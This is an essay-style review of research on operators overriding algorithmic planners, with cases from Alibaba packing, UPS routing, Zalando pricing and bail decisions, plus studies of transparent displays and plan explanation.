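An aid that plans the way its operator does also repeats the operator's mistakes. It would give the van's operator the route she already had in mind, including the late delivery. She would readily accept it, but the company would gain little beyond the time it might save her.

Westin and colleagues concede that matching will sometimes reproduce human errors, and propose using it mainly when an aid is new. As the operator came to trust and use the aid, it would gradually depart from the operator's own method where it could find something better, and so begin to act as a trainer. This is meant to solve a practical problem, since people may not use an aid they don't trust, but may need to use it before they can trust it.

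None of the three experiments tested this proposal. In MUFASA, controllers accepted matching advice more often, which supports the proposal's starting point, but no controller worked with an aid that changed its method over time. The proposal might also be hard to carry out, because MAHALO could not build reliable personal models from six solutions per situation, and an aid that misjudges the operator's method would fail to match it even at the start.

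A more serious problem is that personalised systems can, as Westin warns, increase trust and acceptance regardless of how well they perform. An operator who has seen an aid agree with her for three months has learned little about whether it is right when they differ. If she then accepts its first departures from her method out of habit, she may avoid the error of rejecting a better plan but make the opposite error of accepting a bad one.

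Controllers also work in pairs and hand traffic over to one another. If each controller's aid reinforces personal habits, a colleague may find it harder to understand the situation at a handover. Westin notes that this is why training in such jobs is meant to make working styles more alike.

The MAHALO team later moved away from matching as the main goal. In *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) recommend that an aid look for the best solution, adjust it to the operator's preferences where appropriate, and explain why its solution is better when it goes against them. They also conclude that an aid needs no transparency as long as it is "doing the right thing". The experiment does not support so broad a conclusion, because its controllers judged proposals largely by their own preferences. An operator who has overlooked a constraint will think an aid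 that also overlooks it is doing the right thing.

Gradually reducing the match between the advice and the operator's own method would therefore require a measure of quality besides acceptance, because a rising acceptance rate could mean that the operator has learned when the aid is right, or only that she has stopped checking. For a delivery route, the company could compare the planned costs and later check the actual driving times. An air traffic control organization would first have to decide how many extra miles of flying a wider safety margin is worth.

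## Field data on workers who override a planning system

A company that runs a planning system can record the plan, what the worker did instead, and the result. With the right comparison, these records can show whether the plan or the worker's choice was better, which the experiments with air traffic controllers could not.

### Boxes that workers exchanged for larger ones

Warehouse workers at Alibaba, a Chinese online retail group, receive instructions from an algorithm on which items to pack, in what order and in which box. Conventional algorithms for this task are designed to leave as little empty space in the box as possible. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that workers departed from the instructions on 5.8% of packages. One of the paper's four authors worked for Alibaba.

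The researchers distinguish two types of departure:

- An information deviation occurs when the worker knows something that the algorithm does not, and therefore finds a better solution.
- A complexity deviation occurs when the worker dislikes a difficult instruction, cannot carry it out exactly, or chooses to do something else.

Alibaba's algorithm did not account for items that fold or compress, so workers could pack some orders into smaller boxes than it recommended (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022, *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*). A worker who squashes a pillow into a smaller box and closes the lid has shown that the algorithm was wrong.

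Most deviations went the other way, to a larger box, and these are harder to judge. The order may not have fitted the recommended box, or it may have fitted in only one arrangement, which the worker did not find or did not want to spend time looking for. Sun and colleagues suspected that some workers took a larger box to save themselves effort. A complexity deviation can therefore come from the worker's limited ability, a different goal, or both.

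The researchers changed the instructions rather than pressing workers to follow them. Their new algorithm predicts which orders workers are likely to move to a larger box and recommends a larger box for those orders from the start. According to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, it does this when the predicted chance that the worker would overrule the original recommendation is more than 50%.

The team tested the new algorithm for two weeks in 2018, with 757 workers and 782,360 packages. Alibaba assigned orders at random to the new algorithm or the original one. For the orders the new algorithm targeted, workers switched to a larger box 23.8% of the time, compared with 29.5% under the original algorithm. Average packing time for these orders fell by 4.5%.

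Another version of the abstract, which Northwestern University lists under Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022), reports that the probability of workers deviating fell from 30.1% to 24.5%. Deviating could include changes other than a switch to a larger box. Both pairs of figures are far above 5.8% because they cover orders that the researchers selected as likely to cause trouble, while the 5.8% covers all packages.

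The new algorithm modestly reduced switches, by about six per 100 targeted orders. Under the original algorithm, workers had not moved to a larger box for about 70 of every 100 such orders, so the new one probably also assigned larger boxes to many orders that workers would have packed as instructed. Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, acknowledges that boxes may cost more but reports that shorter delays save more than that, and that Alibaba could save over $2.6 million a year. Her estimate is not independent, because she wrote for the university where one of the study's authors taught.

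The result also changes how we should judge the workers who took larger boxes. Suppose a larger box costs 4 cents more but takes 15 seconds less to pack, and a worker's time costs half a cent per second. An algorithm that minimises only space would select the small box, but the larger box is 3.5 cents cheaper when labour is included. Some of the workers who avoided a difficult instruction may have made the better choice according to goals that Alibaba would accept, even if they only wanted to save effort.

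The experiment does not show how often this was true, because it compared two algorithms rather than workers who followed the recommendations and workers who overrode them. Sun and colleagues report that deviations increase packing time, but workers probably deviate most on awkward orders, which would take longer anyway. A lower rate of deviation is weak evidence of a better plan, because an algorithm that recommended the largest box for every order would leave workers with nothing larger to switch to. The fall in packing time is stronger evidence, because the company wanted faster packing for its own sake.

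### Routes that UPS drivers did not expect

The parcel company UPS faced a similar problem with ORION, a system that tells its US drivers in what order to make their deliveries and pickups. A typical driver makes 140 to 160 stops a day. Holland, Levis and colleagues describe how the system was developed in *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (2017). All five authors worked for UPS, so the savings figures and comparisons with drivers are the company's own.

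Before ORION, drivers roughly followed a "base route", a fixed path through every street in their area. UPS taught them to adjust it for parcels with deadlines and streets with no deliveries that day. The first version of ORION ignored the base route and looked for the cheapest order of stops that met the deadlines. A team followed ORION's routes in a car for several months and concluded that drivers could not use them.

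Holland and colleagues give several reasons for this failure:

- The order of stops changed from day to day, but the parcels were on the shelves in a different order, so the driver would have lost time searching for them.
- The algorithm put deliveries to businesses near the end of the day, when drivers were due to visit them for pickups. The businesses expected their deliveries early.
- Some customers were not where the map showed them, and some distances and travel times were far off.

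A driver who rejected these routes would usually have been right, because the formula left out the time spent searching for parcels and the map had errors. Both are among the sources of disagreement in the van example, but here the planner's model of the problem was worse than the driver's.

UPS gave the team twelve months to prove the idea or end the project. The team built routes by hand for one driver's area in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, to find out what made a route usable, and then added the base route to the calculation. In simplified form, ORION now looks for the lowest value of

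total cost = travel + waiting + lateness + charge for customers served out of their usual position.

The usual position is a range that UPS takes from past deliveries. If a customer has normally been between the third and tenth stop of the day, a route that puts them fourteenth is four positions outside the range. If each position costs $1, the route is worth proposing only if it saves more than $4 elsewhere. A higher charge keeps routes more familiar but gives the algorithm less freedom to shorten them. Planners can change the ranges, and may keep routes closer to the base route before Christmas, when the vans are full.

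Drivers accept consistent routes more easily, and they find parcels faster when they follow the loading order. The penalty for inconsistency therefore partly reflects search time that the first version left out. The team also added penalties for left turns and for zigzagging across busy streets, both of which increase the risk of accidents.

ORION's routes can still look wrong to a driver. Much of the saving comes from avoiding second visits to the same neighbourhood. When deadlines make some second visits unavoidable, ORION may add them near the main delivery area to avoid them in distant neighbourhoods. A driver may therefore pass a nearby street while carrying parcels for it and return later, to avoid a second trip to a distant suburb. As with the van that drove past two customers to reach C on time, the reason lies in another part of the day's route, which the driver cannot see from that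 street. In one example, ORION's route was 30 miles shorter than the driver's.

UPS worked hard to persuade people to accept ORION. It built a computer game in which managers tried to find better routes than the algorithm's. Every driver had to take two simulated ORION rides in their own van before using the system. During a demonstration ride in October 2007, a vice president asked whether UPS had been telling its drivers "to do the wrong thing and rewarding them for it". By the time of the paper, 700 people were working full time on introducing the system. Each driver's route took an average of six days to prepare, including training and map corrections.

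UPS put the total cost of ORION at $295 million and the savings up to December 2015 at $320 million. It expected to save $300 million to $400 million a year, and 100 million miles a year, with all 55,000 drivers using the system. Over 250 working days, that is about seven miles per driver per day. A finance group within UPS that had no stake in the project checked the figures.

A saving of seven miles a day is plausible for a route with 150 stops, but it is unclear how much of it came from ORION's choice of route. The deployment teams also corrected maps, updated records of how long tasks take and trained staff. Each delivery centre had to show a set improvement for at least two weeks before the team moved on, so a centre that had improved for another reason would also have passed. To isolate the effect of the routes, UPS would have needed similar centres that received the same corrections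 and training but kept their old way of choosing routes.

Holland and colleagues write that ORION's adjustments to the base route are better on average than the drivers'. But they admit that some drivers do better than ORION, partly because of weaknesses in the company's data, and that the system misses many things a person would easily notice.

### What the drivers objected to

Drivers' objections reached the public through Teamsters for a Democratic Union (TDU), a reform movement within their union. TDU's *Meet ORION* (2014) reports that the system routed drivers to deliveries on both sides of a divided road they could not cross, and sent them the wrong way down a one-way street because the next stop was closest in raw mileage. TDU also complains that drivers may never run their route the same way twice. It adds that on many routes the driver has to deliver some bulky parcels early or there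 will be no room to move in the truck.

TDU was campaigning against the way UPS used technology to monitor drivers, and it gives no count of bad routes. It was writing early in the rollout, when only about 7,000 drivers had used the system, and it expected UPS to fix some of the faults. But the complaints are specific, and several resemble problems that UPS describes. UPS agrees that inaccurate maps contributed to the first version's failure, and that its data still let some drivers beat the system.

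In the Alibaba study's terms, a driver who refuses to enter a one-way street from the wrong end makes an information deviation. So does a driver who delivers a bulky parcel first to clear a path to the shelves. The second override may look like a mistake in the company's records, because the extra miles appear in the data but the time saved at later stops is hard to attribute to that decision.

Correcting the map would not settle the complaint about changing routes. UPS says that ORION keeps a desired level of consistency, while drivers say the routes are not consistent enough. Both can be true, because the two sides may weigh the drawbacks of an unfamiliar route differently.

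UPS also gave drivers a reason to follow routes they considered wrong. According to TDU, the company wanted drivers to follow ORION's order 85% of the time, and managers called in those who fell short or drove more miles than the system projected. TDU advised drivers who received senseless instructions to report the problem to management, then work as directed and note this in the delivery record. Drivers who take this advice will appear in the data as having accepted the plan.

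### Prices that managers wanted to lower

A company can learn more by preventing some overrides at random and comparing the results. Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, did this with its prices. An algorithm predicts how well each product would sell at different discounts, then sets a discount for each country. It aims for the highest profit that meets a revenue target. Managers who specialise in one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can replace the algorithm's price with a lower one.

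The managers may notice a fashion trend before it appears in the sales data. But they set the same discount in every country, while the algorithm can set different ones. If the best discount for a coat is 20% in one country and 40% in another, a manager who chooses 30% sets it too high in the first and too low in the second.

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which Zalando blocked managers' changes for some products and allowed them for others. Three of the four authors worked for Zalando. The managers did not know about the first experiment, so they could not adapt to it.

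To limit the risk to the business, the first experiment covered only the half of the managers' changes that the company expected to perform worst. The researchers ranked the changes by the difference in predicted profit margin between the algorithm's price and the manager's. The second experiment blocked all changes for the products in the test group.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
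| Managers' changes that Zalando blocked | Those in the half with the worst predictions | All |
| Scale | About 33,000 products in 12 countries | About 650,000 products in 8 countries |
| Duration | 15 days | 13 days |
| Effect of blocking on prices | +30% | About +14% |
| Effect on number of sales | −65% | −39% |
| Effect on revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Effect on profit | +237% | No significant effect |

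(The effects in the second column of results are for products whose prices managers had tried to change.)

In the first experiment, the algorithm's prices were clearly more profitable. The 237% increase looks more dramatic than it is because it started from a low base. The researchers split the products into two groups by predicted quality, and one group was losing money at the managers' prices.

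In the second experiment, the average combined the effects of good and bad overrides. Blocking the half with the better predictions reduced profit, so those managers had improved on the algorithm. Blocking the other half appeared to increase profit, as in the first experiment, but this time the effect was not statistically significant. Huelden and colleagues think the sample was probably too small to detect it.

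They conclude that a company should block the overrides it expects to do badly and keep the rest. The algorithm's own forecasts could identify cases in which the managers were right to overrule it. The authors attribute this to a limit that Zalando sets on how far the algorithm can change a price from one week to the next, to protect itself against bad forecasts. The best price according to the forecast may be a deep discount that a manager can set but the algorithm is not allowed to. In that case, the manager's override fits the forecast better than the price the system proposed.

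Whether blocking the managers' changes improves results depends on the measure. In the first experiment, it raised profit but cut revenue by more than half, and the algorithm is supposed to meet a revenue target. Managers also lower prices to clear excess stock. Two weeks is too short to see what happens to a coat that is still unsold at the end of the season, so the experiments may underestimate the value of some discounts.

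The effect of overrides also varied by product in an earlier field experiment at a retailer of car replacement parts. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet report that Kesavan and Kushwaha found merchants overriding a data-driven tool 71% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.8%. Their overrides helped with products whose sales were still growing and hurt with those in decline. The likely reason is that the software had years of sales data for old products but little for new ones, so the merchants' own knowledge added more when the product was new.

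### Judges who overrule a prediction

In the cases so far, the quality of an override depended on the product or the order, but it can also depend on the person. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who decide on bail with the help of an algorithm. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random choices.

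The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. There is suggestive evidence that this was because these judges were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm did not have and less likely to overreact to very striking events. Their overrides resemble the information deviations of Alibaba's packers.

The 90% is a share of judges, not of overrides. A judge who does worse than the algorithm on average may still be right in many individual cases.

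The study also concerns predictions rather than plans. A bail algorithm estimates what one defendant is likely to do after release, whereas a route planner chooses among many possible orders of stops and must make each choice fit with the others. An operator can sometimes add up two routes and see which total is lower, as with the three-stop van route, but a judge has no such calculation to check. We can therefore infer little from the 90% figure about how often dispatchers or packers are wrong.

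Bail decisions also pose a measurement problem that affects many overrides. If a judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody can observe what that person would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues had to develop statistical methods to estimate these missing outcomes. Zalando avoided the problem by blocking overrides at random, which is easier to justify for clothing prices than for decisions about detention.

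### The same override for different reasons

A record of an override usually contains the action and its result, but not the worker's reasoning. A packer who takes a larger box may have found the arrangement too hard, run out of small boxes or noticed that a vase needed padding, and the data would look the same in each case. Sun and colleagues proposed their two mechanisms to explain the pattern of deviations, but other explanations could also fit that pattern. For example, someone who cannot keep six items and their positions in working memory may choose the same box as someone who is in a hurry.

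McIntosh and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2021 that clinicians chose machine-made radiotherapy plans less often once they were choosing for patients who would actually receive the treatment. The clinicians may have examined the plans more carefully and found real faults, or they may have preferred a familiar plan when a mistake could harm someone. The drop in acceptance doesn't show which explanation is right, but it suggests that acceptance in a test without consequences may overstate acceptance at work.

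In 2026, Amazon was testing software that recommends how many people should work in each area of a warehouse and when to move them. Managers gave many reasons for objecting to it, but there was no reliable measure of outcomes. Some asked engineers to switch it off, according to El HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico*, which relays a Business Insider report. They complained that the software took workers away after a brief dip in packages, although the work could return within minutes. They also said it moved people out of critical areas and ignored that some workers are much better than others at certain physical tasks.

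These would be good reasons for an override if they were true of the case at hand, but the managers had other motives too. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, describes managers who wanted to keep extra staff in their own areas to protect productivity there. Internal documents mention overstaffing and changes to time records that hid working hours. A manager responsible for one area may be right about its needs and still slow the warehouse as a whole.

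Amazon disputed the report's central premise. It said it was testing the software at only a few US sites, that managers still made the final decisions, and that the problems were neither widespread nor persistent.

One of the internal documents argued that nobody could meaningfully measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its recommendations. This is partly right. If managers change most staffing plans, the company sees how the altered plans work but not how the originals would have worked. A half-followed plan can also be worse than either side's own. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show this with a model in which a person sometimes follows the recommendation and sometimes falls back on old habits:

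π_eff = θ π_alg + (1 − θ) π_base.

Here π_alg is the algorithm's way of deciding, π_base is the person's usual way, and θ is the degree to which the person follows the algorithm, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). The resulting mixture, π_eff, is what actually happens. The paper gives examples in which π_eff performs worse than both π_alg and π_base, and others in which it performs better than both.

The van's operator can waste a good plan this way. If she accepts the planner's first step and sends the van straight to C, but then overrides the rest and visits A before B, the route costs 80. That is the same as her own plan and 10 more than the planner's, with twice as much driving as her own. If the company compared only the final costs, it might conclude that the planner's advice had been useless.

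Amazon could test whether the software is right by blocking a random share of managers' overrides, as Zalando did, and letting the rest stand. It would have to exclude overrides made for safety and measure the effect on the whole warehouse rather than on one area.

Without such a test, an operator may never discover that the machine's plans are better. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a theoretical model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a person sees how good a machine's advice was only if they act, for example by ordering a biopsy. Even a rational person can keep overruling good advice indefinitely, because the cases that would correct the mistake never produce data.

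Companies could also ask workers to give a reason for each override. The reasons would help distinguish a closed road from a dislike of the route, and the planner could use them the next day. But workers who expect punishment for deviating have an incentive to give whatever reason their manager will accept, so the answers are most useful where the company can check some of them.

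## Displays that show the constraints behind a plan

A display of the constraints behind a plan can show operators what they left out of their own, just as a company learns what its planner left out when workers explain an override. With the constraints on the screen, an operator can compare the two plans without holding every constraint in memory.

The van's operator expected the route D-A-B-C because she counted only driving time. Suppose her screen draws each route as a bar along a time axis, with a segment for every drive and every stop, and marks minute 40, when the delivery to C is due, with a line. The bar for her own route reaches C at minute 50. She can see the stops she forgot and doesn't have to add up the times herself. The display can also help when the planner is mistaken. If the customer has cancelled the deadline, she can see from the line that the planner is still using it.

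### Ecological interface design

Vicente and Rasmussen introduced ecological interface design in 1992 to make industrial processes safer. It aims to make the constraints of the work and the relationships between them directly visible (Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues, *Ecological interface design*, 2017). Designers first describe the structure of the work in a five-level abstraction hierarchy, then consider who will do the work and what procedure they will follow.

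| Level | What it contains | In the van example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system should achieve | Deliver every parcel at the lowest cost in driving and lateness |
| Abstract function | The laws or principles that govern the work | Every minute spent early in the route delays all later stops |
| Generalized function | The processes involved | Driving and unloading |
| Physical function | The components and what they can do | One van and one driver, who needs 5 minutes at each stop |
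| Physical form | The state and location of each object | A, B and C lie 10, 20 and 40 minutes from the depot |

An operator can move up the hierarchy to see why something matters and down to see how it is done. The five minutes at stop A matter because unloading there delays the later stops, which adds to the cost if the van reaches C late. Moving down, the operator can see that the planner avoids the lateness charge by sending the van on a 40-minute drive straight to C. A map shows only the bottom level, so the van appears to pass two customers for no reason.

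The designers still have to decide what belongs in the hierarchy. If they do not know that the driver would like to finish near his home at C, the display will leave out that preference too.

### Why a display built from experts' wishes can mislead

Designers often ask experts what information they need and display it most prominently. Linegang and colleagues argue that this can worsen disputes over military plans, which they traced to goals that the commander and the software did not share. Experts will mostly ask for information about their own goals. The software's pre-programmed goals, such as saving fuel, already get little of the experts' attention and would then get less space on the screen. A vehicle that turned back early to save fuel would appear to have made a mistake.

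The researchers built a hierarchy for surveillance missions near a coast, with three purposes at the top: gathering intelligence, keeping the vehicles safe and keeping the mission secret. The first conflicts with the other two because a vehicle usually has to approach the enemy to learn anything.

The proposed map draws two boundaries. A blue one marks where the enemy could detect a vehicle, based on the reach of enemy sensors, light, weather and physical barriers. A red one marks where a vehicle could be lost, based on enemy weapons, dangerous weather and the vehicle's own range. The commander can break the red boundary down into these parts. If a path avoids an empty stretch of sea, for example, she might find that the vehicle would not have enough range to return from there. If she has become willing to risk detection, the separate colors would also show her that the planner is still avoiding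 the blue boundary, so she can change its instructions.

This was a design concept with an early prototype, and Linegang and colleagues report no test of whether it improved decisions. They showed it to several groups of experts, who sometimes disagreed about the same feature. Experts who knew the Navy's planning software were generally positive but found notable problems. Those who knew it less well also objected to some basic ideas, such as grouping information that traditionally belongs to different categories.

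The researchers' theory predicts that experts will be harshest about features that relate to the software's own goals, so the team withheld judgment on criticism of those features. People may dislike information they have not yet learned to use, but by the same reasoning the team would also discount valid criticism of a bad feature. To settle this, the team would have had to give commanders good and bad plans, with and without the boundaries, and count how many of each they accepted.

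### Faulty advice in air traffic control

Borst and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in a simulator, with 16 students and staff from Delft University of Technology. The participants knew the display but had no professional experience in air traffic control. When they selected an aircraft, a circular diagram showed the speeds and headings it could fly. Triangular zones marked the combinations that would lead to a conflict with another aircraft.

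The map showed aircraft positions from radar, while the diagram used positions that the aircraft broadcast themselves. In half of the scored runs, one aircraft's broadcast position lagged 7.5 nautical miles behind its radar position. The diagram therefore showed that aircraft's triangle in the wrong place, which could leave a gap that looked safe but led to a conflict. Three of the four proposals in each of these runs were wrong.

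Eight participants had a display with explicit links. Clicking on a triangle highlighted the aircraft that caused it, and pointing at an aircraft highlighted its triangle. The other eight had to match triangles to aircraft by shape and direction. Participants had 30 seconds to accept or reject each proposal before the machine carried it out, and nobody let the time run out.

In complex traffic, participants with links were significantly better at finding the faulty aircraft and explaining the error. But they did not reject significantly more of the wrong proposals, and both groups accepted many of them. The links did not significantly affect workload. In simple traffic with a fault, participants with links took longer to respond.

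The simulator's rules partly explain this odd result. Participants could steer an aircraft only after the machine had proposed something for it, and accepting or rejecting the proposal then gave them control. Ten of the 16, including most of those with links, used the buttons mainly to take over and work around the advice, whether or not there was a fault. So someone who pressed "accept" may not have intended to follow the proposal.

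Borst and colleagues suggest that the links showed participants more solutions, which made them less willing to accept the one the machine proposed. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The group with links gave 167 steering commands and the other group gave 182, which was not a significant difference. Both gave more than the necessary minimum of 128. Some participants were also frustrated because the simulator did not let them move the aircraft they would have chosen. The study did not score the resulting routes, so some of the changes may have been improvements.

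### Reading a long plan with a limited memory

Unlike a conflict between aircraft, a plan with dozens of steps may not fit into one diagram. Tintarev and Masthoff (2016), in *Effects of Individual Differences in Working Memory on Plan Presentational Choices*, tested several ways of presenting such plans. To imitate the competing demands of real work, three of their four experiments had participants memorise eight words, answer questions about a plan on the screen, and then write down the words they remembered.

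In one experiment, 66 people read a written logistics plan of about 125 steps. Some versions grouped the steps under headings, and some required participants to click to see the details. Neither feature improved their answers. People averaged about 4.6 correct answers out of 6 when they had to click and 5.2 when they didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers suspected that hiding parts of the plan made people lose their overview of it.

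Another 67 people saw a diagram of a delivery plan. One version highlighted the steps that involved a chosen object, together with the steps these depended on. Another hid everything else, and a third showed the plain plan. Participants answered 6.4, 5.8 and 5.7 of the ten questions correctly, again without a significant difference. Highlighting did significantly better than the plain plan once the analysis took account of digit span, the longest number a person could repeat from memory. The estimated benefit, in correct answers, was

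8.44 − 1.14 × digit span.

A person who could repeat five digits would gain 2.7 correct answers from highlighting, compared with 0.5 for a person who could repeat seven. The article's coefficients imply that highlighting is more effective for people with poorer memory, although the article concludes that it is less effective for them. The coefficients fit the idea that a display can replace some of the work of remembering.

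That analysis came after the planned tests had found nothing, and a laboratory experiment with 67 other people did not confirm it. The researchers measured visual working memory by asking participants to repeat the order in which squares lit up. People with better visual memory answered more questions correctly, but neither highlighting nor hiding steps had a significant effect, and their effects did not depend on visual memory.

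Highlighting can also mislead people when it marks the wrong steps. In the remaining experiment, students judged whether short statements about a plan were true. They answered about 15% faster when the relevant steps were highlighted than with no highlighting. When other steps were highlighted, they made errors in 8% of cases, compared with 5% without highlighting. They made the most errors on true statements about steps outside the highlighted part, which suggests that they had begun to rely on the highlighting. If a planner wrongly predicts what its operator wants to know, its highlighting could draw her attention away from the constraint that matters.

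All four experiments tested how well people could read a plan. Nobody had to decide whether the plan was a good one.

### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have studied whether people accept or reject an aid's advice. Their experiments concern transparency, the degree to which an interface shows what the machine is doing and why. Participants choose one of two unmanned vehicles for a mission. Each vehicle has scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover it, and the importance of each score varies between missions. Conditions along the route, such as rain, can change the scores. An aid recommends one vehicle, and the participant accepts the advice or picks the other.

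Suppose a decision aid gives travel time 80% of the weight when comparing two vehicles. Vehicle 1 has a travel-time score of 20 and vehicle 2 has a score of 22, where lower is better, but rain on vehicle 1's route adds 5 to its score, making vehicle 2 faster. If the aid leaves out the rain, it will recommend vehicle 1. A low-transparency display shows only the weight of each score. A high-transparency display also shows a bar for each score, with symbols for the conditions the aid included, so the operator can spot the error from the missing rain symbol.

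Three of these studies allow good and bad advice to be examined separately. Gegoff and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, compared high and medium transparency. Tatasciore and colleagues (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave 131 students 200 missions each, with an aid that was right 75% of the time. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, first tested 73 students with an aid that was right 80% of the time.

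| Study | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected | Decision time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gegoff and colleagues (2023), high against medium transparency | 94% against 88% | No significant overall difference | Shorter | Lower |
| Tatasciore and colleagues (2024), high against low | Significantly more | No significant difference | Shorter | Lower |
| Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), first experiment, high against low | 92% against 88% | No significant difference | No significant difference | Not compared |

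In all three, the fuller display led people to accept more good advice but did not help them reject more bad advice. But in a systematic review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2024), van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir describe research in which people improved at both. Bhaskara and colleagues found in 2021 that greater transparency made people worse at rejecting bad advice.

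Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much more harm accepting a bad plan does than rejecting a good one. If the aid is right 80% of the time, raising the acceptance rate for good plans from 88% to 92% means operators accept 3.2 more good plans per 100 proposals. If both errors are equally harmful, the rejection rate for bad plans would have to fall by 16 percentage points to cancel this gain. If accepting a bad plan is ten times as harmful, a fall of 1.6 points is enough. The 2025 experiment could easily have missed such a small fall, because each participant saw only about ten bad plans per display.

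Anyone who compared the fuller display with the map could see the errors. The researchers think participants often did not examine the display closely enough. They may have had little reason to, since a green outline already marked the vehicle that the aid rated better on each score.

The two 2025 experiments tested a possible remedy: letting participants decide when to open the fuller display, on the theory that people study information more carefully if they have asked for it. Participants opened it on 39% and 43% of missions, and some never did. In the first experiment, they opened it more often for missions they considered difficult. Having the choice did not make their decisions more accurate than a fixed display did, and in the first experiment it raised their workload. An operator who has forgotten a constraint may also think the problem is easy and see no reason to ask for more information.

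In the 2024 experiment, about half of the participants also saw whether the aid was "highly" (90%) or "somewhat" (60%) confident. When the aid was less confident, they rejected more of the bad advice but also more of the good, took longer and reported a higher workload. Overall, the information made no difference. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, also found no benefit from confidence estimates in a simulated task of avoiding collisions at sea. In another experiment, they told people beforehand which features of the situation the aid used. This increased both compliance and performance without taking up space on the screen.

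Removing the recommendation is a more drastic way to make people look at the data. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested this with 142 students in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*. Without a recommendation, participants were slightly better at noticing whether the displayed information was accurate (94% against 93%), but they chose the right vehicle less often (85% against 89%). The choice figures combine missions with good and bad advice. The extra information improved choices only when a recommendation came with it.

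Showing more information did not consistently slow participants down. They took 14.2 seconds to reach a correct decision with no extra information, 19.9 seconds when the display added only the calculated scores, and 15.7 seconds when it also showed how each condition had changed those scores. Average workload, in the same order, was 51, 59 and 53 out of 100. The fullest display probably saved participants from having to work out where the scores came from.

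Most of this evidence comes from students who had learned the aid's scoring rules and chose between only two options. They shared the aid's goals, so the experiments cannot show whether transparency settles a conflict over goals. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 professional ship navigators interpret information from an autonomous collision-avoidance system. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency in such a system affected navigators' situation awareness and performance, but not their mental workload.

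### Choosing what to put on the screen

Extra information is most likely to help if it includes the constraint that makes the machine's plan better than the operator's, and if the screen combines the figures for her. Designers could look for such constraints by removing one constraint at a time and checking whether the planner's choice changes. In the van example, removing either the deadline or the time at the stops makes D-A-B-C the best route, so both belong on the main screen. A weight limit that the van never approaches can stay in a menu. The check has to be repeated for each day's deliveries because the constraints that affect the route may change.

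If a display shows too much, the operator has to find the important constraint herself, which brings back the memory problem the display was meant to solve. Hiding details behind clicks only partly helps, because people may not open them or may lose their overview when they do.

Operators may override a plan needlessly when a display shows many workable options without showing how good they are. The diagram in the Delft experiment marked which headings were safe, but did not rank them by the length of the detour. An operator who sees several safe headings has little reason to prefer the machine's. In the MAHALO experiment, too, fuller displays sometimes reduced controllers' agreement with the advice. Showing the operator how her own option scores against the machine's would let her see whether an override gains anything, provided she accepts the scoring formula.

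To catch bad advice, the operator also needs something to check the machine's data against. The Delft participants could compare the diagram with the radar. Van-planning software could show when someone last confirmed the deadline at C. A dispatcher who sees that the entry is three days old can then call the customer before sending the van past two other customers.

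## Explaining an unexpected plan or choosing a more expected one

Even with the constraints on the screen, the operator has to work out why the plan differs from the one she had in mind. A planner can help by correcting the parts of her understanding of the problem that make the plan look wrong, which researchers call model reconciliation. It can also avoid the disagreement by proposing an explicable plan, which is close to what she expects but may be worse than the planner's best plan. Sreedharan and colleagues describe both methods as uses of the machine's estimate of what a person believes. Another method, contrastive explanation, doesn't need this estimate because it starts from the operator's question about why the planner didn't choose her plan.

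### Finding the smallest correction

Model reconciliation applies when a plan has the lowest cost in the planner's model M_R but not in the operator's model M_H. An explanation E is a set of corrections to M_H. The 2017 paper *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* calls an explanation complete if

C(π, M_H + E) = C_min(M_H + E).

Once the operator has accepted the corrections, no other plan is better. The aim is to find the complete explanation with the fewest corrections.

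To explain a plan, a program writes the human's model and the planner's model as lists of small facts, such as "moving requires a tucked arm". It starts from the human's list and changes one fact at a time to match the planner's. After each change, it solves the planning problem again and checks whether the original plan is now optimal. It tries single corrections first, then pairs, then larger sets, beginning with facts about actions that appear in either the human's or the planner's plan.

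Suppose the van's operator has left out three things that the planner includes: the time at each stop, the deadline at C with its charge for lateness, and a limit of 80 parcels. The parcel limit has no effect because today's load is 50. As the earlier example showed, learning only about the stop times or only about the deadline would not change her preference. Together they make the planner's route the cheapest, so the explanation consists of these two facts. An operator who already allows for the stop times needs to be told only about the deadline and its charge.

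A simpler program could list every difference between the models, including the parcel limit, but that list may be very long. It could instead list only the differences that concern actions in the proposed plan, which is quick but may omit the fact that rules out the operator's own plan.

The shortest explanation can also stop working when the operator learns something else. This happened when the person watching the Fetch robot heard about its torso as well as its arm. If the explanation had included that tucking the arm also lowers the torso, the plan would still have made sense to her. The 2017 paper calls an explanation monotonic if no further true fact about the planner's model can undo it. Such explanations are longer, but they suit an operator who works with the same planner every day.

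### When a correct explanation is too hard to use

An operator with a coarse mental model of the problem may be unable to use a correction to it. If the van's operator thinks of a route only as a line on a map, her model leaves out time, and she can't relate a deadline at minute 40 to the route until she starts tracking when the van reaches each stop.
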